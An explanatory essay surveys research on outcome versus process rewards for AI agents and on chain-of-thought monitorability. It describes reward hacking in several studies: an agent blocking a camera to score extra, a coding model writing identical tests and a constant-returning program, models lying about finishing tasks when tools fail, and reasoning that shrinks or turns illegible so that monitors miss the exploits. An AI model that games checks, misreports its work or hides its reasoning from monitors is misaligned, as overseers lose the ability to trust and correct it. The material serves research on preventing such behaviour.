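In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) argue that agents should learn from the consequences of their actions. They object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert decides whether an action is good without seeing what it does. An agent trained this way can't discover strategies the expert underrates, so they think its performance will hit a ceiling. They would instead use grounded rewards, which are signals from the environment. A health assistant's reward could combine the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor's could be the user's exam results. People can also supply grounded rewards, for example by reporting that a cake tasted good after eating it, instead of judging the recipe.

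The objection extends to reasoning. Silver and Sutton cite Lightman and colleagues as an example of reinforcing steps that match human thinking, and they place that work in an "era of human data" that they expect to end. An agent that imitates human thought may inherit human errors. If its training data came from a thousand years ago, they write, it might explain a physical problem in theistic terms. Human graders from that period would presumably have approved of the explanation. People corrected such ideas by testing them against the world, and Silver and Sutton want agents to do the same.

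Their main example from mathematics is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. It reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This result supports their case in environments that reliably distinguish valid results from invalid ones. A heart-rate monitor is a much weaker check on a person's health than a proof checker is on a proof.

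Silver and Sutton accept feedback during a task. A health assistant, for example, could receive heart rates every day, long before anyone knows whether a fitness plan has worked. They also want agents to learn a *world model*, which predicts the consequences of an action, including its reward. The assistant could then compare recommending a gym with recommending a podcast before doing either. Such predictions could support progress rewards. But Silver and Sutton reject step rewards that depend on an expert's opinion of the action in advance.

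They acknowledge that no single signal can capture everything a user wants. They suggest using a neural network to select and combine signals to suit the user's goal, and gradually correcting its choices based on the user's satisfaction. They concede that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods, and that agents may be harder to interpret if they stop reasoning in human terms. But they expect people to notice many bad rewards and correct them before they do serious harm.

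A reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, accepts much of Silver and Sutton's forecast about future agents but strongly disagrees that it is straightforward to make such agents obey people or care about human welfare. The correction they describe works only if the user can tell something is wrong. If the fitness assistant found a way to improve the readings without improving the user's health, a user who judged it by the readings would be satisfied.

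### Supervising the plan instead

Three years earlier, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun had made nearly the opposite case in *The spectrum* (2022), published by Ought, a research organisation working on automated literature review. They proposed breaking a long task into short, self-contained subtasks and training a system on human demonstrations and feedback for each one. A process-based business adviser would imitate decisions that look good beforehand to a supervisor who examines them with AI tools, whereas an outcome-based adviser would learn which trades and hires to make from the eventual returns.

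Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons for preferring process supervision. First, some important tasks have no usable outcome data. A policy can take thirty years to show results, for example, which is too long to repeat the trial a million times. Second, where outcome data is available, a capable system may learn to game the measurement. They note that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its plan and its parts, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed.

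Stuhlmüller and Byun also saw why developers might abandon their approach. A developer can almost always do better on any single metric by adjusting all the parts of a system together to raise the final score. The parts then lose their separate meanings, so nobody can check them one at a time. They note that this had already happened in computer vision and language processing, where end-to-end training beat more structured systems. The later success of outcome-only training for reasoning fits their expectation.

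The two proposals suit different tasks. Stuhlmüller and Byun's reasons are much weaker when a result arrives quickly and is hard to fake, as with a formal proof. If the result takes decades, even Silver and Sutton's agent has to act on predictions. The proposals conflict most on tasks in between, such as running a business for some months, where there is a result to reward but the agent has many ways to make it look better than it is.

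### How MONA assigns credit

Researchers at Google DeepMind have developed a training method for such cases, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, start from how ordinary reinforcement learning assigns credit. At step $i$ it favors the action that maximises

$$r(s_i,a_i) + \sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j),$$

the reward now plus the expected later rewards, discounted by $\gamma$. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's opinion:

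$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer may be a person, a model that predicts human judgements, or a rule in code.

The agent works through a whole task, as in ordinary training. The developer then splits the record into single steps, adds the overseer's approval to each step's immediate reward, and updates the model as if each step were a complete task. Nothing that happens at step 5 can therefore change the credit for step 2. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer understands the purpose of each step.

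The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, where an agent gets a high reward from an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. For example, an agent might weaken a check and exploit it later. Ordinary training gives the first step credit for the later gain, while MONA gives it credit only if the overseer approves of weakening the check. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the hack, as long as the step that prepares for it doesn't look useful.

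Uesato and colleagues had already treated each line of a maths solution as a separate episode. MONA applies the same idea to actions and also requires that approval not depend on observing what the action led to. This rules out progress rewards estimated from how often an agent goes on to succeed.

The agent still has an incentive to win approval for its current action, including by making the action look better than it is. MONA therefore doesn't prevent one-step hacks, such as flattering a user.

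### Blocking a camera

One of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments uses no language. In most versions, the agent moves around a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. It gets 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. The researchers want it to push in only one box. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera's view with one box, push in the other, and then push in the first.

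The intended reward is +1 for the first box and −1 for any further box. With invented but plausible numbers of moves, the two strategies compare like this:

| | One box, 8 moves | Camera blocked, both boxes, 20 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Reward the agent receives | 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 | 2 − 0.20 = 1.80 |
| Intended reward | 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 | 1 − 1 − 0.20 = −0.20 |

The penalty for moving can't correct this. An episode lasts at most 50 moves, so pushing in both boxes always earns at least 1.50, more than any honest solution.

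MONA's approval scores each action by how much reward a precomputed policy, which solves the task as intended, could still collect afterwards. A move that leaves the intended solution 6 moves away gets an approval of 0.94, while a move towards blocking the camera that leaves it 10 moves away gets 0.90. Each move also costs 0.01, so the agent compares 0.93 with 0.89 and heads for the hole. The comparison doesn't include the second point, which would come many moves later.

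The agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, and the agent trained over a long horizon learned to block the camera. The same happened when the researchers used neural networks and a standard learning algorithm instead of exact calculation. When they started one agent from a policy that always cheated, training with MONA removed the cheating in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch. The method can therefore remove a hack an agent already uses, as well as keep an agent from finding one.

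Under the same formula, an agent that found the camera already blocked would still have a reason to push in the second box, because it would earn that point immediately. MONA removes the reward for creating the opportunity.

Farquhar and colleagues then made the overseer worse by adding random noise to its approval. In the example above, the good move leads by only 0.04, so even modest noise can reverse the order. With noisier approval, the agent had to optimise over more steps to do the task well. Looking further ahead lets the agent count the real point for the first box, but eventually the point for the second box too. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave strong performance without cheating.

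Without approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, since every move carries the same penalty until a box is close to the hole. But it avoided cheating better than an agent with very noisy approval. In another version, the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, and it could safely look further ahead when it needed more boxes. A developer who doesn't know how long the shortest hack is would have to choose a cautiously short horizon.

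These results show clearly how the incentives work, but the approval came from a policy that already had the intended solution. They provide little evidence about whether a person could give useful approval in an environment nobody has solved.

### Writing the tests before the code

In the second experiment, the agent was a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. For each Python problem, it wrote ten tests and then a program, and its reward depended on how many of its own tests the program passed. Training used 649 of the dataset's 1,149 problems.

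Another copy of the model graded the tests. A test scored 1 if its input was valid and its expected output was correct, 0.3 if only one of these held, and 0 otherwise. The grading deliberately excluded coverage, so ten copies of one correct test could earn full marks. The reward for the code was the share of tests passed minus 0.002 for each character of the program. The average test score had a tenth of the weight of the code reward.

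Consider an honest attempt in which the tests are varied and correct, and a 250-character program passes eight of them. A cheating attempt repeats one easy test ten times and passes with a 40-character program that returns a fixed value:

| | Varied tests, honest program | One test repeated, fixed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Reward for the program | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 | 1.00 − 0.08 = 0.92 |
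| Credit for writing the tests, ordinary training | 0.40 | 1.02 |
| Credit for writing the tests, MONA | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Ordinary training gives the repeated test a far higher reward because it makes the next step easy, while MONA rewards both sets of tests equally.

The training results matched the calculation. After about 500 training steps, when asked to sort a list, the ordinary agent wrote ten identical tests that used an already sorted list, then a program that returned its input unchanged. It later settled on repeating a single test and returning a constant. The MONA agent sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, MONA earned less training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

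After 300 to 400 steps, both agents were writing better code, and the early signs were easy to miss. But on a problem about capitalising the first and last letters of each word, the ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences.

Both agents had the same step rewards, including the one for correct tests. The step reward on its own did not prevent the hack, because ordinary training still applied the program's reward to the test-writing steps. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to make outcome training safe by adding a reward for good steps, because which steps receive credit for the outcome matters just as much.

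Because of the tie under MONA, the reward also gave the agent no reason to write varied tests. It probably kept writing them because the model already tended to. Simple tests are easier to get right, so the grader may even slightly favor them. MONA also doesn't prevent a one-step hack on the second turn, where the program can list the expected answers to the tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve, and they think this subtly affected what it explored.

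### What an overseer can't foresee

MONA lowers performance whenever the overseer fails to see the value of a good action. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer might give a conventional move a 55% chance of winning and a surprising move like this one 40%, when the surprising move's true chance is 70%. MONA would then teach the conventional move, and the agent's chance of winning would be 15 percentage points lower. Ordinary training could find the better move by playing the games out.

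This is the ceiling Silver and Sutton describe, and Farquhar and colleagues accept it deliberately. In Go, the rules define winning perfectly, so a strategy that wins is good even if nobody understands it. When the reward is imperfect, a high-scoring strategy that nobody understands may be good, or it may have reached a situation where the reward is wrong, and people may not be able to tell which.

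MONA can do somewhat better than imitation. If the approval equals the reward an expert would collect after the agent's action, MONA picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this policy does at least as well as the expert, assuming perfect optimisation. If the approval comes from an optimal policy, MONA is also optimal.

A developer could raise the agent's potential performance further by showing the overseer more of what happens next, but this weakens the protection against multi-step hacking. Farquhar and colleagues rank the options. In one of the safest, the overseer predicts whether an action would help if the overseer had to finish the task. In a less restrictive option, the overseer assumes that the agent will continue. In a still less restrictive one, the overseer runs the agent forward in a simulator and scores the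 result. With a perfect simulator, the agent would have much the same incentives as in ordinary training. In another of their tasks, multi-step hacking returned when the researchers had a frozen model finish each episode and used the result to give approval.

The MONA paper doesn't recommend the method for current systems, whose reward hacking it considered detectable and fixable at the time of writing. Its aim was to understand the trade-off before developers have agents whose plans people can't evaluate.

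### Step values from an agent's own attempts

The opposite design derives step rewards directly from outcomes. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, tested this design on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. A typical goal is to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. The agent types commands such as "go to shelf 1" and has 30 actions to reach the goal.

The method, AgentPRM, repeats three stages:

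1. The current agent plays thousands of games. For every action $a$ in situation $s$, Choudhury averages the rewards that followed in all the attempts that contain it:

$$\hat Q(s,a)=\frac{1}{|G(s,a)|}\sum_{\tau\in G(s,a)}\ \sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,r_k.$$

$G(s,a)$ is the set of those attempts, and $t$ is the turn on which the agent took the action. If five attempts opened the same fridge after identical histories and three succeeded, the value without discounting is 0.6.

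2. A process reward model learns to predict these values, so that it can score actions the agent hasn't tried.

3. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring actions more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the agent that played the games. The process then starts again with the new agent.

The values only partly separate good steps from bad ones. A situation includes the whole history of the game, so fewer attempts share the same situation later in an episode. When only one attempt reaches a situation, the action's label is only the discounted result of that attempt. A pointless detour in a successful game therefore gets a good label, as it would under GRPO. The reward model has to compensate by generalising across similar situations.

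Choudhury started with a 3-billion-parameter model that had learned from example games, and ran three rounds. The second column gives the success rate when the agent proposed 16 actions at each turn and the reward model picked one:

| | Success (%) | Success with best of 16 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 64.9 | 67.9 |
| Round 1 | 73.9 | 84.3 |
| Round 2 | 85.8 | 88.8 |
| Round 3 | 88.1 | 91.0 |

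For comparison, GPT-4o succeeded 65.7% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 76.1%, both prompted, without training on the game. These rates are from 134 games outside the training distribution, so the last round's gain amounts to three games. The improvement over all three rounds is too large to be chance. But the comparison is with imitation and prompted models, so it doesn't show that training with step values works better than ordinary training on the final result alone.

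The reward model was only one of the limits on the first round. With the same reward model, taking half the training situations from an expert's games raised peak success from 73.9% to 82%. Prompting the agent to try different strategies during training raised it to 84%.

AgentPRM updates the agent one turn at a time, as MONA does, but its scores come from later results. An action that sets up a successful hack would therefore get a high score. This matters little in ALFWorld, because the game can check whether the mug is hot and in the cabinet.

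Choudhury also built a version for tasks without an outcome reward. InversePRM learns to tell an expert's actions from the agent's own, and rewards the agent for acting like the expert. With 10,000 expert games, the agent scored 82.8% after one round and 86.6% after two. Imitating the same games directly gave 63.4%, and the expert scored 91.0%. Choudhury argues that an agent that only imitates can't recover once it leaves the expert's path, whereas one trained with InversePRM practises in the game and learns to correct its mistakes.

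### When the step score and the success rate part

In one run, Choudhury trained the reward model on 10,000 games and kept optimising the agent against it. The success rate began to fall after 400 training steps, dropping from 82% to 70%. The process reward on validation data kept rising, so someone watching only that score would have thought the agent was still improving.

The agent had moved away from the games used to train the reward model and found actions that the model scored too highly. Choudhury trained several reward models on different parts of the data, hoping their scores would diverge when this happened, but all the scores rose together. The success rate was the reliable warning, but it takes a lot of resources to keep measuring. Retraining the reward model on the new agent's games between rounds reduced the problem.

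In ALFWorld, the learned step score was wrong but the outcome was right, so new outcomes could correct the score. On the grid, blocking the camera earned the agent real points from the environment, so more outcome data would only have confirmed that cheating worked. Silver and Sutton's grounded rewards are therefore a good remedy for a faulty step score, but not for an environment that rewards cheating.

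A noisy reward model can also damage an agent early on. In another run with 10,000 games, success dropped from about 64% to 32% before recovering. Choudhury then mixed in advice from a reference policy $\mu$ that succeeded only 65% of the time, using the target

$$(1-\alpha)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a)+\alpha\,A^{\mu}(s,a),$$

where $A^{\mu}$ measures how much an action improves the reference policy's prospects. At $\alpha=0.5$ the agent improved steadily and reached 82%. The reference policy's values came from 70,000 games, so the extra data may explain much of the stability. At $\alpha=1$ the method becomes a form of imitation, so it doesn't carry the guarantee of potential-based shaping.

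### Checking a step without words

An ALFWorld command is a sentence, so a person can often judge whether it makes sense. But a robot may send a stream of motor commands, and an agent may plan by passing numbers through a learned model of the world. Anyone who wants to reward steps in these systems first has to decide what counts as a step.

Step-level feedback could come from checking the states an agent predicts. If the agent predicts that pushing a cup will move it ten centimetres, a sensor can check the prediction afterwards. Rewarding accurate predictions comes close to a soundness reward for the agent's model of the world, but an accurate prediction can be part of a bad plan. For example, an agent whose plan led to a box blocking the camera would still pass if it had predicted this correctly.

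The check also requires a prediction that someone can compare with the world. Ought's example of an outcome-based system is MuZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi without human data. It has a component that looks like a world model, but training only requires its parts to work together to choose good moves. Its internal states need not correspond to anything a person could recognise, so there may be no prediction about the cup to compare with the real one.

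Subgoals are easier to check. A program can verify that the agent is holding the mug, and later that the mug is hot. But someone still has to judge whether each subgoal belongs in the plan, because a program can verify "box in front of the camera" as easily as "box next to the hole".

A developer could also treat a whole sequence of actions as one step, such as a robot's complete grasp, since a single motor command is too small to judge. But Farquhar and colleagues advise making a step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, because MONA can't prevent a hack that fits inside one step. They also suggest letting an agent explain an action before the overseer scores it, though this may make it easier for the agent to talk the overseer into approving it. An agent that doesn't use language can't offer an explanation.

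The experiments on these questions are still small. The camera grid experiment shows that step rewards can work without text, but its world had only a few boxes and its overseer knew the answer. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* uses a model that can interpret images to help shape rewards, which might reduce the need for people to score each situation. Choudhury proposes, but doesn't test, an agent that learns a world model, plans several actions ahead, carries out the first, then replans. Silver and Sutton also argue for world models without presenting an experiment.

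If an agent does plan this way, its world model could also supply the step rewards by predicting where each action leads. Farquhar and colleagues' ranking suggests that the agent would then have no incentive to exploit features of the real world that the model leaves out, such as a camera, but would still have an incentive to exploit whatever the model does represent. The agent might also learn to choose actions whose results the model wrongly predicts to be good, as Choudhury's agent did with its reward model.

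## Does outcome-only training degrade reasoning?

Studies of how outcome-only training affects a chain of thought have reached opposite conclusions. Some find that the reasoning becomes sounder or easier to monitor, while others find that it becomes decorative, garbled or misleading. Part of the conflict arises because "good reasoning" can mean at least four things, and a solution can be good in one sense and bad in another.

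### Four properties of a chain of thought

Nina's solution, which adds the ribbon's length to its price and still gets the right answer, illustrates how the properties come apart:

| Property | What it means | Nina's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | The steps are correct | No, the second step is wrong |
| Causal importance | The model's answer depends on the steps it wrote | Unknown, since the model may have settled on 1.50 before writing anything |
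| Legibility | A reader can follow the text | Yes |
| Monitorability | A reader can predict some relevant property of the model's behavior | Yes, if the property is whether it uses the wrong method |

The evidence on soundness is fairly reassuring. Uesato and colleagues found that trace error barely changed when outcome training followed imitation, and Wen and colleagues, using the CoT-Pass@K metric, found that sound solutions became more common. But a model could pick an answer immediately and then write a flawless derivation that had no influence on it, which would mislead a reader who took the derivation as the reason for the answer.

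### How to test whether the answer depends on the reasoning

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested causal importance by interrupting the model. They let it write a chain of thought of $T$ tokens and an answer. Then they cut the reasoning off after $k$ tokens, made the model answer at once, and recorded the probability $p_k$ that it gave to its original answer. Their measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), is the average distance between these probabilities and $p_T$, the probability after the full reasoning:

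$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,\,p_T).$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which here treats each probability as a weighted coin and measures how different the two coins are. It is zero when the probabilities are equal and, with natural logarithms, never exceeds 0.69. Suppose the probability of the answer jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 at some point in the reasoning and stays there. The score depends on when the jump happens:

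| When the model settles on its answer | CIR |
|---|---|
| Before it writes anything | 0 |
| After a tenth of the reasoning | 0.04 |
| Halfway through | 0.18 |
| At the very end | 0.37 |

A model can therefore score low even when part of its reasoning was essential, because it may solve the problem in its first few lines and spend the rest checking its work. This explanation is less plausible for a score very close to zero.

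The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether the reasoning text alone leads to an answer. Yu and colleagues deleted the final answer wherever it appeared in the reasoning. They then asked another model, GPT-4o-mini, to reach an answer from the remaining text, once with the question and once without it. A chain of thought scores 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they differ. If the reasoning is vague, GPT-4o-mini needs the question to reach an answer, so the two answers tend to differ. A second verifier gave almost the same scores.

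Nina's solution would probably pass. Without the 1.50, a reader still learns that she has 6 euros and the ribbon costs 4.50, and can subtract. Neither measure tests whether 4.50 is justified, so a solution with false steps can still score high. Yu and colleagues also call sufficiency permissive, because a chain can pass with some steps missing. Low sufficiency is more informative, because it means a reader gets very little from the text.

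### What happened on 40 tasks

Yu and colleagues mainly studied Qwen2.5-3B, a model that could follow instructions but had never gone through RLVR. They trained it on puzzles from ReasoningGym, which has more than 100 kinds whose answers a program can check, and chose 40 kinds that the model could already sometimes solve. For each kind, they ran GRPO on 20,000 examples with a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens.

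Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. Sufficiency fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. Larger gains in accuracy tended to come with larger gains in sufficiency (a rank correlation of 0.57), but the correlation with causal importance (0.17) was weak enough that it could be due to chance.

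The models' written reasoning helps explain the numbers. On geometry problems, the trained model wrote out slopes and line equations and then calculated where the lines crossed. On puzzles that require a series of changes to a grid of numbers, its answers improved, but its reasoning shrank to a plan that restated the instructions and showed no intermediate grids. The most extreme case came from another model, Llama 3.2-3B, on the number puzzle futoshiki. By the end of training, its entire chain of thought was "reasoning process here", the placeholder from the prompt's format instructions.

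With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, most tasks ended with low causal importance and low sufficiency. With a 7-billion-parameter model, sufficiency generally improved, but causal importance still ended near zero on some tasks. DrGRPO, a variant of GRPO, produced equally uninformative reasoning on the five tasks where the researchers tried it.

The results were much better on the hardest level of MATH, the set of competition problems that Lightman and colleagues used. Accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. The accuracy gain was 45 points, so 50 points isn't a fixed threshold.

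Yu and colleagues print a solution to illustrate this improvement, but they didn't measure whether the model's reasoning was correct. The problem asks for the area of the region between $y=|x|$ and $y=-|x|+3$, which is a square with an area of 4.5. The trained model instead describes a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which also has an area of 4.5. Its reasoning is longer and more detailed than before training, and a reader can easily follow it to the answer, but it is wrong in the same way as Nina's.

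### Why accuracy can rise while the reasoning decays

Yu and colleagues suspected that the model didn't need its reasoning on many of these tasks, so they repeated the training with a prompt that made the model answer directly. On tasks where the reasoning had scored below 0.15 on both measures by the end of training, the version without reasoning did about 5 points better on average. On the other tasks, the version with reasoning did 18 points better.

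Wen and colleagues' theorem helps explain why outcome rewards would not preserve the model's written reasoning in the first group. Training favors correct reasoning only if it leads to right answers more often than incorrect reasoning does. If the model settles on its answer before it starts writing, both lead to right answers equally often, so training favors neither. The text can then shrink to a stock phrase without lowering the reward. In the grid puzzles, the network apparently learned to compute the answer before writing the first word of its reasoning.

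Even if this explanation is right, reasoning could still be useful for those tasks. The comparison shows only that the reasoning this small model learned to write didn't help. If a model could already work through the grids step by step, doing so might have improved its answers, and outcome rewards would then have reinforced the habit. The correlations give some support to this idea. Tasks that began with higher causal importance tended to end with it (0.40), and the tendency was stronger for sufficiency (0.62).

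### Rewarding the model for using its reasoning

If the outcome reward is indifferent to the reasoning, a developer can add a reward that isn't. Yu and colleagues tried

$$R_{\text{outcome}}+\alpha\,\mathrm{SR}\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{outcome}}+\beta\,\mathrm{CIR},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. To save computation, they measured causal importance at only ten points in each chain. Each solution gets a single extra number, so these aren't step rewards, but they do grade the chain of thought.

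With either weight set to 1, both properties improved and accuracy stayed close to that of outcome-only training. Rewarding one property generally improved the other. Accuracy rose more slowly at first with the extra rewards. They didn't help on tasks the model could hardly ever solve, because they contain no information about how to solve a task.

A model could inflate its sufficiency reward by copying the question into its reasoning, because the second model would then have the question in both conditions. Yu and colleagues also scored the solutions with a stricter version of the measure that removes paraphrases of the question. The gains shrank but didn't disappear, so copying explains at most part of them.

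The printed solutions still give reason for caution. One task is to find the minimum number of swaps needed to make a string of ones and zeros alternate. The model rewarded for causal importance fills two lists with unexplained numbers and answers 557. The model rewarded for sufficiency counts ten swaps for each of two patterns, then concludes that the minimum is −1 "because both scenarios require the same number of swaps". Both solutions contain more calculation than the vague outline that outcome-only training produced, and a reader can at least see that something has gone wrong. But neither reward makes the calculations correct. A developer would need a soundness reward for that, or a task where false steps usually lead to wrong answers.

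### When the text stops making sense

Reasoning can also become illegible without becoming vague. In 2025 Arun Jose gave 14 models graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and had a language model grade how readable their reasoning was. Ten were reasoning models: R1, R1-Zero, two models from the Qwen family and six versions of Anthropic's Claude. All the reasoning models except Claude sometimes wrote passages a person could hardly follow, then returned to normal language for the answer. In one chemistry solution, R1 wrote that "the benz Sibelius would have lost the D from C2".

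Reinforcement learning is a likely cause of the illegibility, because DeepSeek-V3, which shares a base model with R1 and R1-Zero, almost never wrote illegibly. The effect isn't inevitable, since the Claude models reasoned legibly, although Jose notes that they may have had less reinforcement learning of this kind. Illegibility increased towards the end of long chains and on harder questions, and had little to do with a model's size.

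Jose tested whether the strange passages mattered by cutting off the reasoning of QwQ, a Qwen model, where it became hard to read and making the model answer from what was left. Incorrect answers rose by 36%. The model may have been reasoning in text that people can't easily read, but the cut also removed any readable reasoning that came later and put the model in an unfamiliar situation, either of which could also have caused errors.

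Jose then sampled 100 answers to each question and compared legibility with correctness. Readable solutions were correct more often on some questions and less often on others, and the average correlation was only 0.061. If garbled text helped the model think better, garbled solutions should have been right more often. Jose favors the explanation that training reinforces everything in a successful answer, including words that only help to trigger the next useful step. This fits GRPO, which gives every token in an answer the same credit.

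*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a project from the SPAR research programme's autumn 2025 cohort, describes deliberate attempts to produce illegible reasoning. The researchers used GRPO to train two small models distilled from R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on maths problems, and varied three sources of pressure.

One factor was the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks improbable words. At a temperature of 1.5, with an extra reward for variety, accuracy on GSM8K held steady or rose while the text filled with foreign words and fragments of code. The arithmetic between them remained readable. In a problem about saving for a phone, the model still wrote that 800 minus 240 is 560 and divided by 80 to get seven weeks. At a temperature of 1.3, or without the extra reward, almost none of this happened. A longer run on a larger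 collection of problems did produce nonsense words without the extra reward, so duration may matter as well.

Another pressure came from rewarding the models for drifting from the reference model instead of penalizing them for it. The models mostly solved the problem in plain language and then added hundreds of meaningless symbols. At a low temperature of 0.3, their output often stayed legible throughout.

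The last was a token budget, which was meant to compress the reasoning into a dense code but failed to. With a budget of 50 tokens, a model ended up padding its text to the right length and guessing. In another run, where the budget shrank gradually, accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%, and the remaining reasoning was generally readable.

These experiments suggest that a model can learn to write nonsense and ignore it. They don't rule out that a larger model, trained for longer, would start to use the nonsense. The researchers acknowledge that their models were small and some of the pressures unrealistic. A commenter on the post describes training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to make forecasts, with a penalty for straying from a set length. Its reasoning decayed into near-gibberish when the set length was well above what seemed to help the model. The commenter had deleted the logs,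 so this is only an anecdote, but it fits the pattern that reasoning decays when the reward doesn't depend on its content.

### Evidence that reasoning stays monitorable

A monitor doesn't need perfect reasoning. It needs enough information to predict one thing, such as whether a model is cheating. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, built a suite of 13 test environments at OpenAI to measure this. They score a monitor by multiplying two rates:

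$$\text{g-mean}^2=\text{TPR}\times\text{TNR},$$

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real cases that the monitor flags and TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of other cases that it leaves alone. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and wrongly flags 10% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.25. Unlike plain accuracy, the score doesn't change merely because one model cheats more often than another.

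The 13 environments use three designs. In six, the researchers change the model's input, for example by adding a hint about the answer, and the monitor has to tell whether the change influenced the model. Two contain maths and physics problems with only a few routes to the answer, and the monitor has to find one of those routes in the reasoning. In the other five, the result reveals what the model did. For example, if tests pass on an impossible programming task, the model must have tampered with something, and the monitor has to detect that.

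Guan and colleagues found most leading models fairly but not perfectly monitorable. A monitor that saw only the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and answers. They also found that reinforcement learning hadn't meaningfully reduced monitorability. This is the best evidence about large-scale training because it comes from a developer with access to its own training runs.

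Guan and colleagues found one clear weakness in monitoring. In some environments, every tool the model tries to use fails, and a dishonest model then claims to have done the task. Monitors missed many of these lies. Guan and colleagues think this is because the model can tell such a simple lie without any reasoning. That agrees with Korbak and colleagues' argument that monitoring is most reliable when a model has to write its plan down.

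There is even evidence of improvement. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, followed two models through 800 steps of GRPO with rewards only for accuracy and format. The models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, had already learned to write long reasoning. For most of the tests, the researchers added a hint to a question and asked whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that the hint had changed the answer. Earlier work had suggested that this kind of monitorability rises early in training at no extra cost. Xiong and colleagues found that the rise depends heavily on the training data. Averaged over both models and several kinds of test question, the score changed as follows:

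| Training data | Highest gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The first column uses the highest score each model reached during those steps. Some of the early gain may therefore be luck, since the best of several noisy measurements tends to be too high. Science training slightly reduced the 4-billion-parameter model's monitorability on science questions and reduced it considerably on code. Instruction-following tasks, which require an answer to obey stated constraints, helped the most. After 800 steps of other data alone, the larger model's peak was 0.542 and the smaller one's was 0.420. When 600 steps of that data were followed by 600 steps of instruction-following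 tasks, the peaks rose to 0.639 and 0.566. Part of the difference could come from extra training, since the combined schedule ran for 1,200 steps rather than 800.

Greater capability didn't reliably bring greater monitorability. For the larger model, better maths performance went with lower monitorability in maths. Xiong and colleagues associate the gains in monitorability with less varied responses and more attention to the prompt, not with answers that depend more on the reasoning. A model can therefore become easier to monitor while its chain of thought still has little effect on its answers.

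### Learning to cheat without writing it down

All of these training runs used rewards that were at least meant to match the task. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, studied what happens when the reward pays for something else. They trained each of three open models twice, once with a true reward and once with a misspecified one. The prompts were identical, and neither reward looked at the reasoning:

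| Task | What the prompt asks for | What the misspecified reward pays for | Hack rate afterwards (%) | Monitor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | A response within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100 | 0.08–0.31 |
| Judging | A fair comparison of two responses | Preferring the one by Gemini to the one by Claude | 93–100 | 0.01–0.04 |
| Coding | A program that passes every test | Passing some tests but not all | 59–67 | 0.00–0.27 |

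The ranges cover the three models. The score is the intervention version of Guan and colleagues' measure, and the intervention is the choice of reward. The monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, received the task and the chain of thought but not the output. On average, it flagged only 18% of the outputs that exploited the reward.

Despite these scores, the monitor may still be more useful than a coin toss. A monitor that catches 18% of cases and never raises a false alarm scores 0.18, below the coin's 0.25. Its alarms can be trusted, although it would miss more than four cases in five.

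The models didn't write deceptive plans. In the length task, they reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote up to three times that length. In the judging task, they rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response. In coding, some runs kept a draft of the program in the reasoning, where the monitor could detect the bug, while in others the chain of thought shrank to phrases such as "Output code". A stronger monitor helped when the reasoning contained clues, but not in the judging task, where it contained almost none.

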